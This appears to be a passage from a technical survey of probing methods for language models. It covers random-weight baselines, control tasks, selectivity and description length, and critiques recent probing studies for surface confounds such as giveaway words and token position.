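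If the trained network were just another random one, its score would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all *B* + 1 networks, so its chance of coming first would be 1/(*B* + 1). With 100 random networks, the smallest possible *p*-value is therefore 1/101, or about 0.01. If three of the 100 matched or beat the trained network, *p* would be 4/101, or about 0.04.

Méloux and colleagues tried this on three tasks, with 100 random networks:

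- **Sentiment of film reviews.** No layer of BERT differed significantly from the random networks.
- **Part of speech.** Only the middle layers did.
- **Coordinates of places.** The probe predicted where a place is from its name. The embeddings alone, i.e. the vectors that enter the first layer, gave an *R*² of about 0.45, meaning that the probe accounted for 45 percent of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained network did better than the random ones in its late layers.

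The sentiment probe used the average of the vectors in each text, and an average of random word vectors still depends on which words the text contains. With labels, a probe can learn that "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews, whatever the encoder has learned. This helps explain the sentiment result, which looks odd because BERT classifies reviews well once fine-tuned. The set-up with 300 sentences may also have been too small to reveal a modest advantage, because accuracy measured on 300 examples can easily be off by 3 points.

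A probe fails the test when it does not decode a property from the trained network significantly better than from random ones. Méloux and colleagues caution that the information may still be present. Sentiment may be decodable from both. The test therefore assesses whether the encoder learned a property, but gives little evidence about whether the property is decodable.

A significant result can still come with a small effect. On the coordinates, the trained layers improved only slightly on the random ones, but by the end the gap was about 25 standard deviations. A researcher who tests many layers also faces the original problem with the salmon, that some tests can pass by chance. BERT's smaller standard version has 12 layers, and the simplest correction divides the usual 5 percent threshold by 12, which gives about 0.004. No result could pass that threshold with 100 random networks, because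 the test would need at least 239.

### Choosing what to randomise

Besides randomising the whole network, Méloux and colleagues list randomising a single block, rotating the representations at random, using a partly trained version of the network, and shuffling the labels. Each tests something different. For instance, keeping the trained word vectors and randomising everything above them would test what the later layers add. This matters when much of the information comes from the word vectors, as it did for tense in Ravichander and colleagues' experiments.

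Controls that use shuffled labels and random weights can give opposite results for the same probe. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models can locate tampering in their own activations. They gave OLMo 3 32B, a language model with public training checkpoints, a list of nine sentences and added a vector to its activations for one of them. They then tested whether a linear probe could identify that sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt.

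Before any training, the probe was right 37.2 percent of the time, compared with 11.3 percent with shuffled labels. That gap is too large to be luck, but it isn't evidence of learning, because the network's weights were random. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe reached 98.3 percent, while the model's own answers were still at the chance level of 11.1 percent. In the released base model, the probe reached 99.1 percent and the model's own answers reached 89.6 percent.

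Memorising words cannot explain this success on random weights. Rubin and colleagues also added vectors in random directions to three untrained networks, and tested the probe on sentences it had not trained on. It identified the altered sentence 31.5 percent of the time just after the list and 21.5 percent after another 256 tokens, compared with about 11 percent without an added vector. The architecture passes traces of the added vector on to later tokens, even with random weights. Rubin and colleagues therefore argue that a model's success at locating the change is limited evidence that it can report on the rest of its computation.

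A probe can sometimes succeed on an untrained network because the property is easy to read from the input. In *Probing Chemical Language Models*, Karnysheva, Klakow and Lee (2026) probed eight trained and six untrained models for 78 parts of molecules, such as rings and acid groups. The models read molecules as text in a notation called SMILES. Probes on the first layer of the untrained models did very well on rings, but not on most other structures. This is probably because SMILES writes the atoms of aromatic rings in lower case, so a probe mostly needs to detect lowercase letters. Benzene, for example, is c1ccccc1.

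On average, training made the other structures easier to decode, especially in the upper layers, and every model improved clearly on carboxylic acids, amides and ketones. But one model barely improved overall, and another got slightly worse. A few structures, including the rings thiophene and furan, became harder to decode in every model after training. Karnysheva and colleagues call these structures "unlearned", but the lower scores may only mean that training made a surface detail of the input less prominent. Zhang and Bowman's encoders likewise got worse at identifying neighbouring words as they got better at syntax.

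## Can a probe succeed on meaningless labels, and does the cost of success reveal it?

A probe can predict meaningless labels with more than 90 percent accuracy, as long as each word keeps the same label throughout the text. Hewitt and Liang showed this with control tasks, in which labels are assigned at random. Voita and Titov then measured how many bits it takes to describe the labels, including the bits needed to describe the probe. Random labels took many more bits than real ones, even where a probe predicted them more accurately.

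### Random tags for every word

In their part-of-speech control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "the" might always count as a plural noun. A probe can memorise these tags even though no encoder can have learned them. They drew the tags at roughly the frequencies of the real tags in text, so that the two tasks had a similar mix of labels. A control with a new random label for every token, as in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026), doesn't measure how much a probe can memorise.

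Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table gives the results for ELMo's first layer, in percent.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, using at most 10 combinations of features | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
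| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the probe raised its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. The small gain on the real tags may therefore reflect the probe's greater ability to memorise, although even the linear probe memorised a lot.

Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units reduced memorisation and barely lowered accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a probe during training and is commonly used to reduce overfitting, did not reduce memorisation. With dropout, the probe with one hidden layer got 93.4 percent of the random tags right, slightly more than without it.

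Selectivity is harder to interpret when the real task is difficult. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. In the control version, every word had one of three fixed rules: point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer got 92.3 percent right on the real task and 93.0 percent on the control, so its selectivity was −0.7. The control task has only three possible rules per word, while the real one depends on the structure of the sentence, so the negative score doesn't mean that ELMo lacks grammar. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) also found negative selectivity for two measures of grammatical distance, which depend more on context than on which word is present. A selectivity of 5 on one task and 25 on another is therefore weak evidence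 of which property the encoder represents better.

### Comparing layers by what a probe can memorise

Selectivity is more useful for comparing representations on the same task. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's two layers with an untrained recurrent network that ran on ELMo's trained word vectors.

| Representation | Linear probe, real tags | Linear probe, selectivity | Hidden-layer probe, real tags | Hidden-layer probe, selectivity |
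|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

With the hidden-layer probe, ELMo's second layer scored slightly lower than the untrained network on real part-of-speech tags. But the same probe got 95.5 percent of the random tags right from the untrained network and only 88.2 percent from the second layer, so word identity was harder to read from the second layer. To reach nearly the same accuracy on real tags, the probe probably relied more on something that ELMo had learned. Someone who looked only at accuracy on real tags could miss this and conclude that the second layer had learned nothing about part of speech.

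The same reasoning casts doubt on the first layer's lead over the second, since word identity is easier to read from the first layer. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* therefore reopens the question of which layer better represents part of speech, but doesn't settle it.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) tested this directly. It gave a probe both the word vector and the layer's representation, then subtracted the performance of a probe that had only the word vector, so that a layer got credit only for what it added to the word itself. Without this correction, the first layer gave 0.20 bits of information about coarse part of speech beyond the word vector's score, and the second gave 0.16. With it, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. So about half of the first layer's lead over the second came from easier access to the word.

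### Sending the labels as a message

Selectivity requires a second task and depends heavily on the size of the probe. Voita and Titov wanted a measure that would include the effort needed to reach a score and wouldn't require searching for the right probe.

They imagine a sender, Alice, who has the representations and their labels, and a receiver, Bob, who has only the representations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both had the same trained probe, she could use short codes for labels that the probe considers likely and long codes for surprising ones. A label to which the probe gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits, so the total for *n* labels is

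−Σ log₂ *p*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*), summed over *i* from 1 to *n*,

where *xᵢ* is a representation and *yᵢ* its label. A label with probability ½ costs 1 bit, and one with probability 0.87 costs about 0.2. Without any probe, Alice could treat all *K* possible labels as equally likely and spend log₂ *K* bits on each. That is 1 bit for a yes/no label and about 5.5 bits for one of 45 tags.

This total is the quantity that ordinary training minimises, apart from the unit. But Bob doesn't have the probe. If the bits needed to send it weren't counted, Alice could put all the labels into its weights and the message would take no bits. Description length therefore includes the bits needed to convey the probe, which Voita and Titov calculate in two ways.

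The variational code includes the probe's weights in the message. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a prior *α*, a probability distribution for the weights. Training then produces a second distribution, *β*, which is narrow for weights that need an exact value and wide for weights that don't. The cost is

KL(*β* ‖ *α*) − E[Σ log₂ *p*_θ(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*)],

where E is the average over weights *θ* drawn from *β*. The KL term measures, in bits, how far *β* departs from the prior, and it is the cost of the probe. The remaining term is the cost of the labels. For example, suppose the prior for a weight is a normal distribution around zero. Fixing the weight close to zero, with an uncertainty one hundredth as wide as the prior's, costs about 6 bits. A weight that makes no difference can keep its prior distribution and costs nothing.

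Voita and Titov train the probe with a prior that favours removing whole units, so their method also shows how large a probe is needed to predict the labels.

### Learning along the way

The online code avoids sending weights. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design, its starting weights and its training procedure. Alice sends a first block of labels without a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. If the blocks end at *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on up to *t*_S = *n*, the cost is

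*t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*_θᵢ(labels *tᵢ* + 1 to *tᵢ*₊₁ | their representations), summed over *i* from 1 to *S* − 1,

where *θᵢ* are the weights after training on the first *tᵢ* labels.

A made-up example has 1,000 yes/no labels, divided into blocks that end at the 100th, 200th, 400th and 1,000th labels. In one case, the labels follow a strong pattern, which the probe learns from the first 100 examples. In the other, they follow a weak pattern, which it learns slowly.

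| Labels sent | Examples used to train the probe | Cost with a strong pattern | Cost with a weak pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | none | 100 × 1 = 100 bits | 100 × 1 = 100 bits |
| 101–200 | 100 | 100 × 0.2 = 20 bits | 100 × 0.9 = 90 bits |
| 201–400 | 200 | 200 × 0.2 = 40 bits | 200 × 0.6 = 120 bits |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 600 × 0.2 = 120 bits | 600 × 0.3 = 180 bits |
| Total | | 280 bits | 490 bits |

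A standard probing experiment would train one probe on all 1,000 examples and report its accuracy, which might be about the same in both cases. The code lengths differ because they include every stage of learning.

The online code also indirectly measures how many bits it takes to learn the probe. Suppose that both final probes need 0.2 bits per label. Someone who already had the final probe could then send all the labels in 200 bits. The online code needs 80 more bits for the strong pattern and 290 more for the weak one because the probe has to be learned along the way.

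Voita and Titov used eleven blocks, the first with 0.1 percent of the data and the last with half of it. The online code works with an ordinary probe, so it is easier to use than the variational code. Researchers still use the online code. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), for instance, combines it with random labels.

### Real and random tags in ELMo

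Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with both codes. Layer 0 is ELMo's word vectors, before the network has added any context. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Each cell gives the result for the real tags, then the result for the random tags.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (percent) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
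| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

Sending the tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits, so even the random tags compress well. But they always need a longer code than the real tags. In layer 1, the variational code for the random tags was more than five times as long, although the probe's accuracy on the two sets of tags differed by less than 6 points.

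In layer 0, the probe predicted the random tags more accurately than the real ones, yet the code for the random tags was over 60 percent longer. The word vectors in this layer contain no context, so they can't show whether "running" is a verb or a noun in a particular sentence. This limits accuracy on the real tags but not on the random ones, which never depend on the sentence.

The random tags need a longer code because the probe has to learn them word by word. If a text has 40,000 different words and a random tag takes 4 bits, a table of the tags alone takes 160 kilobits. Real tags follow rules that cover many words. ELMo computes its word vectors from the letters of each word, so a probe could probably learn a rule for words that end in "-ing" and apply it to words it hasn't seen. But this rule comes from English spelling, so a shorter code for the real tags doesn't prove that ELMo learned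 parts of speech.

Voita and Titov tried ten versions of the probe, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0 of the probed model, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones in eight of the ten versions, all except the two with 50 units. Description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Voita and Titov count accuracy as wrong when it is higher for the random tags. That makes sense only if the aim is to find out which labels follow a simple rule, because the random tags were in fact easier to predict.

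The probe trained on random tags also ended up larger. Their variational probe started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units. After training on layer 1 with the real tags, it kept 664 inputs and hidden layers of 55 and 35 units. With the random tags, it kept 824 inputs and hidden layers of 272 and 260 units. Training determined these sizes automatically, whereas Hewitt and Liang found their small probes by manual search.

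Description length was also more stable than accuracy. The difference in accuracy between layers 1 and 2 was so small that changing the random seed could reverse their order, while the code was consistently shorter for layer 1. Across the ten probes, the online code in layer 1 ranged from 87 to 96 kilobits for the real tags and from 477 to 790 for the random tags. The code length for memorised labels therefore still depended a lot on the probe, but the gap between the two tasks was large enough to tell them apart with any of the probes.

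### A weaker result for untrained networks

Voita and Titov then compared ELMo with a version that kept its trained word vectors but had random weights above them. They used seven tasks, with probes whose input was limited to the words being labelled. The figures below are for the trained network first, then the random one.

| Task and layer | Accuracy (percent) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
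|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, layer 1 | 97.8 / 95.7 | 209 / 273 | 192 / 294 |
| Phrase types, layer 1 | 86.4 / 77.6 | 603 / 877 | 570 / 1,081 |
| Named entities, layer 1 | 95.0 / 93.5 | 27 / 34 | 27 / 35 |
| Coreference, layer 2 | 92.2 / 90.4 | 56.8 / 54.3 | 55 / 65 |

The code was usually shorter for the trained network, but the gap was much smaller than in the comparison with random tags. On part of speech, the random network's variational code was 31 percent longer than the trained network's, and its online code was 53 percent longer.

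With the variational code, the word vectors alone needed 483 kilobits for part of speech. The random layers reduced this by 210 kilobits and the trained layers by 274, so random weights achieved 77 percent of the trained layers' reduction. With the online code, they achieved 62 percent. For accuracy, they achieved 68 percent of the trained layers' improvement. Description length was therefore not clearly better than accuracy at separating what ELMo had learned from what any network of its design would provide.

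Coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, was a small exception. In layer 2, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random network than for the trained one, although the online code was shorter and the standard probe more accurate for the trained network. The probe that Voita and Titov trained for the variational code was also slightly less accurate on the trained network, at 90.3 percent against 90.5 on the random one, so the reversal may be due to how that probe was trained. The exception shows that a code length is an estimate that depends on the training method.

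These results fit what description length measures. As with Zhang and Bowman's untrained encoders, a probe on the random network can learn from the labels how real tags relate to neighbouring words, and do so with a moderate code length. Random tags have no such relationships. A short code is therefore good evidence that the labels follow a fairly simple rule in the representations, but a researcher must still compare against an untrained network to find out whether training produced that rule.

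### Can an encoder add information at all?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the whole attempt to separate what a probe learns from what a representation contains. They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the representation *R* reduces uncertainty about the tag *T*:

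*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*),

where *H* is uncertainty in bits. A basic theorem, the data-processing inequality, says that no computation on a sentence can increase the information it contains about its tags. BERT almost certainly also gives different vectors to different sentences, so in principle someone could work back from the vectors to the sentence. No information is lost either, which means that

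*I*(*T*; BERT(*S*)) = *I*(*T*; *S*)

for a sentence *S*.

If probing measures mutual information, the result is known before the experiment starts and is about language rather than BERT. The same argument would apply to an untrained network that gives every sentence different vectors. Pimentel and colleagues also conclude that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, because it gives the closest estimate of mutual information.

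The theorem is correct, but it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. An encrypted document contains the same information about its topic as the original, although almost nobody can use it without the key. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines usable information as what a chosen family of functions can extract. Under this definition, computation can create usable information, for example by decrypting the document.

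Hewitt and colleagues apply this idea to probes. They note that giving every sentence its own number would preserve as much mutual information as BERT does, yet the numbers would be far less useful. They conclude that estimating mutual information isn't the goal of probing. If probes are restricted to linear functions, the uncertainty that remains about a label *Y* given the representation *R* is the lowest average value of −log₂ *f*(*Y* | *R*) that any linear probe *f* can achieve. The usable information is how much lower this uncertainty is than the uncertainty without *R*.

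Pimentel and colleagues allow that BERT may make information easier to extract, and they urge researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously. Their experiments support the point. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context, on part of speech in eleven languages. BERT did better in only five, by at most 8.8 percent of the total uncertainty about the tags, and in Turkish it was 4.2 percent behind. True mutual information couldn't be lower for BERT, because its vectors in principle determine the word and therefore its fastText vector, so the probes measured what they could extract after training on limited text.

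Usable information and description length define ease of extraction differently. Usable information depends on how well the best function in the family predicts the labels, however many examples it takes to find that function. In the example with 1,000 labels, if the best probe needed 0.2 bits per label for both patterns, their usable information would be the same, but their description lengths would still be 280 and 490 bits.

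Pimentel and colleagues also criticise control tasks. The best possible probe for a control task looks up each word in a table and guesses the most common tag for new words, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing probes that memorise badly. They ask why anyone should want that, since people also learn a language partly by memorising words. The objection is fair if the claim is only that the tags are decodable, but memorisation is a problem for the claim that the encoder learned parts of speech, because the probe's table came from the human labels.

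### Do representations already contain the control labels?

Control tasks are based on the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) challenge this assumption using the language model GPT-2. They reason that if success on a control task depended only on the probe, it should be about the same for any representation. To test this, they compared the trained model with a copy with randomly reset weights.

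| Method | Trained, real tags | Trained, random tags | Reset, real tags | Reset, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

As an alternative to a probe, Li and colleagues used "prompting". Instead of training a classifier, they trained vectors to put in front of the text so that the model itself would output the tag. On the reset model, this barely beat always guessing the most common tag, so the method seems to learn little by itself. But its selectivity on the trained model was the lowest of the three methods, which would suggest that it learns the most by itself. They conclude that accuracy on random tags depends on the representation as well as the probe.

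GPT-2 contained the identity of each word in a form that helped the method look up the word's random tag. It did not contain the tags themselves, which were drawn without reference to the model, so nothing in its training could have matched them. A control task therefore measures both how well a probe can memorise and how easily it can recognise the words.

Hewitt and Liang relied on this second factor when they compared ELMo's layers, so the result weakens their argument less than it may seem to, but it does matter for anyone who uses selectivity to rank methods. The effect can also change direction. Random tags were easier to predict from Hewitt and Liang's untrained network than from ELMo, but harder to predict from the reset GPT-2. One likely reason is that the untrained network kept ELMo's trained word vectors, while Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights.

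### Choices behind a code length

The variational code depends on the prior, as *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) points out, and a researcher can always choose a prior that gives a favoured probe a short description length. The paper also warns against valuing simplicity too highly. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, vectors that ignore context gave higher part-of-speech accuracy than BERT at every level of probe complexity, by one of its measures. In English, looking up each word in a dictionary gave 86 percent accuracy.

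They recommend harder tasks, such as working out the grammatical structure of whole sentences. On this task in English, BERT scored 0.57 on a measure that combines the probe's accuracy and simplicity, compared with 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for a one-hot encoding of words.

The online code needs no prior for the weights, but *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that its length still depends on the choice of learning algorithm. A training procedure that works badly on small samples will make every pattern look weaker.

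Code length also depends on the amount of data. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, object that description length measures a property of a dataset of a certain size, when researchers may want to know how hard it is to learn a predictor of a certain quality. Suppose, in the same example, that after the first 1,000 labels the slower probe improves to 0.1 bits per label while the other stays at 0.2. The slower probe starts 210 bits behind and gains 0.1 bits with every label, so it catches up after another 2,100. With 10,000 labels, the slower probe has the shorter total code, at 1,390 bits compared with 2,080, even though neither representation has changed.

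### Do the random tags count as a weak pattern?

Michael and colleagues also cite Voita and Titov for their warning about weak patterns. The results for random tags clearly support the broader point that a probe can reach high accuracy without simple structure in the data. Voita and Titov say that description length measures the "strength of the regularity" in the data, so it is reasonable to call a pattern "weak" if it takes many bits to learn.

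Their experiments don't show that probes succeed by adding up many faint features. They varied the size of the probe's hidden layers but not the length of the representations. The random tags also depend on word identity, which ELMo's word vectors encode strongly. In layer 0, the variational probe kept 427 inputs for the random tags and 406 for the real ones, but its first hidden layer kept 214 units for the random tags and only 33 for the real ones. So the probe needed only slightly more features to fit the random tags, but it had to combine them in more complicated ways.

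A property spread across many faint features would probably also have a long online code, since a probe needs many examples to learn it. In the earlier illustration with 1,000 such features, the probe needed about 10,000 examples to reach its full accuracy. A long code can therefore come from pooling faint features or from memorisation, and its length alone doesn't show which. Keeping each word within a single block would help tell them apart, just as testing on new words does for accuracy.

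## Do probes on current language models still have this fault, and which checks catch it?

Probes on current language models can still score well for reasons that have little to do with what the model learned. In one 2026 study, a probe for ambition classified 92 percent of held-out texts correctly from the last layer of Llama 3 8B. Its accuracy fell to about 50 percent when the researchers randomised the training labels, so it seemed to pass a standard check. But a probe that used only the average of the model's word vectors, before any layer had processed them in context, was right 87 percent of the time.

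That study and three others from 2025 and 2026 show what the common checks can detect. All four used open-weight models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, which are less capable than the best current models.

### What randomised labels rule out

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, built the ambition probe to monitor what a model is "thinking" about using little compute. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write pairs of short texts. Both texts in a pair imitated the same sentence from a book, but only one implied ambition. They removed pairs that contained words such as "ambitious" or "aspire". They did the same for investigation, democracy and envy, and trained linear probes on seven models.

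As a control, researchers trained some probes on random labels and others on representations of random input, then tested both on the real data. Accuracy dropped to around 50 percent in every layer of every model. They concluded that the probes were not learning the concepts on their own.

This conclusion is too strong. One of their texts about ambition begins "I aim to reach a million followers this year", while its counterpart begins "I need the followers to see this". If words like "aim" and "reach" are more common in the ambition texts, a probe can learn to detect those words and do well on new texts. Random labels break the link between words and labels, so this probe would also fall to 50 percent. The control therefore can't distinguish it from a probe that detects a concept the model has formed.

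Random labels test whether a probe can separate the classes by chance. This was a real possibility here because the probe for investigation had only about 5,800 training texts for 4,096 features. But the held-out test already guards against this, so random labels mainly help estimate the score to expect without any signal. That estimate is useful if one class is more common or if researchers pick the best of many layers.

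The result for averaged word vectors is more informative. Averaging discards word order, so most of the ambition probe's success could come from which words a text contains. The vectors were trained, but Zhang and Bowman's results suggest that training matters little when labels are plentiful.

Abdelwahab and colleagues argue from a test with longer texts that the models represent more than word content. They generated 50 stories per concept, each with 32 sentences, only two of which implied the concept. The average output of a probe on the latest word's representation rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell again afterwards. The output of a probe on the running average of all representations did not. However, a running average over a whole story dilutes the two relevant sentences with many others. An average of the word vectors in the current sentence would have been a fairer comparison,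 and might have tracked a concept such as ambition just as well.

### Comparing a probe with the text alone

A classifier that sees only the text can test directly whether words give away the label. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) used one in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* when studying how language models assign responsibility and blame. They probed for five factors from psychology: whether a person acted intentionally, acted freely, could foresee the outcome, could have prevented it, and had a duty to do so. In one story, a general allows a strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that workers are inside one of them. A platoon leader knows about the workers and orders a strike on that building anyway.

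After a model has written out its reasoning, the probes read the representation from which it predicts its verdict. For the constructed stories, Yu and colleagues tested each probe on a type of setting missing from its training data, which limits memorisation. Accuracy for intention and obligation approached 90 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance, in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models.

When the labels were shuffled, probe accuracy stayed near chance in all five models, so all five passed that check. A harder test compared the probes with a text-only classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters from the story. Probes trained on the real labels beat this classifier in most layers of Llama 3.1 8B and the two Qwen3 models, but not consistently in the two smallest models, which have 1 and 1.5 billion parameters.

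The results for the three larger models are positive, since their probes also generally beat a third control, which compressed each representation to 64 random combinations of its features. But the text-only classifier had two disadvantages. Yu and colleagues describe its input as the story alone, which seems to leave out the question that names the person to judge. If so, it received the same input for the general and the platoon leader, although only one of them knew about the workers. It also could not recognise when a new word in an unfamiliar setting meant the same as a word from its training data, information that a language model's word vectors can provide. A classifier using averaged word vectors from both the story and the question would have been a stronger control.

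The model's written reasoning could also have revealed the answer, for example by stating that the general did not know. Yu and colleagues checked this by probing the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Average accuracy was 73.8 percent at that token and 71.1 percent at the verdict, so the probes did not depend on the written reasoning.

### Position in a chain of thought

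A probe can also exploit where in a text a representation comes from. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested for this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They had each model solve problems step by step and saved its representation at every token of this "chain of thought". They then asked the model the same question, told it to answer immediately, and replaced its representation at the end of the prompt with one of the saved ones. They labelled the saved representation "recovering" if the model now answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't.

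Mehrafarin and Konstas tested whether linear probes could predict this label for questions outside the training data. Earlier work had found that representations from early in the chain recover the answer more often, so a probe could do well just by estimating the position. They used two controls. One gave all representations at the same position the same random label. The other shuffled the real labels among representations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but randomized which questions had the successes.

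The table shows average AUC over 25 tasks, where 0.5 is chance. Selectivity is here a difference in AUC.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity, random label per position | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity, shuffled within position | 0.284 | 0.263 |

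Position therefore explains only a small part of the average score, but it matters much more on some tasks. For multi-step arithmetic in Llama, the probe's AUC was 0.879, but the control with labels shuffled within each position still reached about 0.70. Shuffling all labels without regard to position would have hidden the effect of position, because the control would have scored about 0.5.

All 50 probes, one for each combination of task and model, beat the control that shuffled labels within positions. Qwen's result on causal judgement questions means little, because its probe had an AUC of 0.524, barely above chance, and beat the control only because the control scored about 0.48. The other 49 results are good evidence that the probes detect something besides position.

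The probe could still be detecting how easy the question is. Suppose every representation from an easy question recovers the answer and none from a hard question does. A probe that detects only easy questions would then score perfectly and beat both controls, but it could not distinguish between two representations from the same chain. Measuring the AUC separately within each question would test for this.

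They also calculated a direction for each question from the difference between its recovering and failed representations. Turning the representation at the end of the prompt towards this direction raised Llama's average accuracy from 46 to 85 percent, but using the average direction over all questions in a task left accuracy at 46 percent. So recovering and failed representations differ within a question, but much of the difference seems specific to that question. This makes the concern more serious, because a probe can't rely on question-specific differences when it is tested on new questions.

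### Changing the wording

If a probe relies on surface features, changing those features while keeping the meaning should lower the probe's score. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this on probes that distinguish true statements from false ones. They added one to five typos to each statement, inserted punctuation marks every 5 to 25 characters, rearranged it to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated it into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses whether they are true.

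They trained new probes on each altered version, so a lower score means that truth is harder to decode from the altered text, not just that an old probe failed to transfer. They compared the scores with perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to the model, and used it to estimate how much the text differs from the training data.

Probes on Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple statements, but this fell as perplexity rose. The table gives the slope of this relationship for a probe with hidden layers and for the model's own answers when asked whether each statement was correct. A more negative slope means a steeper decline, but the slopes are standardised, so they don't give the loss in AUC points.

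| Model | Simple statements, probe | Simple statements, model's answers | Exam questions, probe | Exam questions, model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.64 | −1.76 | −1.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.37 | −5.30 | −0.92 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.08 | +0.29 | +0.45 |

Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance to their training data. Llama 3.1 8B's own answers deteriorated at least as fast as the probe did, which suggests that the model itself processed the altered text poorly. Some of the decline may come from misreading rather than missing knowledge, since a typo in a name can make a statement ambiguous.

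In the 70B model, the probe deteriorated much faster than the model's answers. The probe may have relied on patterns in familiar wording that the model's answers did not depend on. The model may also have computed the answer only after it was asked, while the probe had to use the representation at the end of the statement. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer for each probe using the original text and kept it for the altered versions, which may exaggerate the decline.

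The probes found patterns that held for new statements but weakened when the wording changed. A high score on the original text therefore correctly shows that truth can be decoded from such text, but it is a false positive if taken as evidence that the model represents truth independently of wording.

A flat slope can mean that a probe never worked, so the Gemma models may only look robust. Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes because its AUC started at 0.59 and had little room to fall. The linear probe on Gemma 3 4B may also never have worked, since its slope was 0.00 on all four datasets, with a standard error of 0.00.

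Negation barely changed the probes' AUC, which Haller and colleagues take as a sign of robustness, but a new probe could score just as well by using the same features with the opposite sign, because negating every statement reverses every label. If the original probe detected the familiar pairing of Oslo with Norway in "Oslo is in Norway", the new one could use that pairing to label "Oslo is not in Norway" false. Earlier work had found that probes trained on ordinary statements fail on negated ones, as we would expect if they rely on such features.

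### Do smaller probes test for faint patterns?

Abdelwahab and colleagues also limited their probes to the directions in which the representations of the original book sentences varied most. In Llama's last layer, the ambition probe scored 84 percent with 40 directions and 88 percent with 80, compared with 92 percent with all 4,096. Because they chose the directions without using the labels, these scores are fairly good evidence that the probe didn't need thousands of weak signals. The probe could still have relied on giveaway words, since these may affect the same directions.

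The random compression that Yu and colleagues used is less helpful here because it can't show whether a probe pools faint features. In the earlier illustration with 1,000 faint features, compressing them to 64 random combinations would lower the best possible accuracy from 94 to about 66 percent, but one strong feature among 999 useless ones would give about the same result.

### Matching checks to faults

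Each check addresses a particular alternative explanation, so a probe can pass several and still mislead. Because none of the four studies reports a comparison with an untrained network, even their best results don't show how much of the decodable information came from training.

| Fault | Checks that can expose it | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chance fit | Held-out data; randomised labels | Any real pattern, including giveaway words |
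| Word memorisation | A fixed random label for each word; tests on new words | Cues that also work for new words |
| Surface confound | A text-only classifier; changed wording | Cues that the classifier can't detect or that survive the change |
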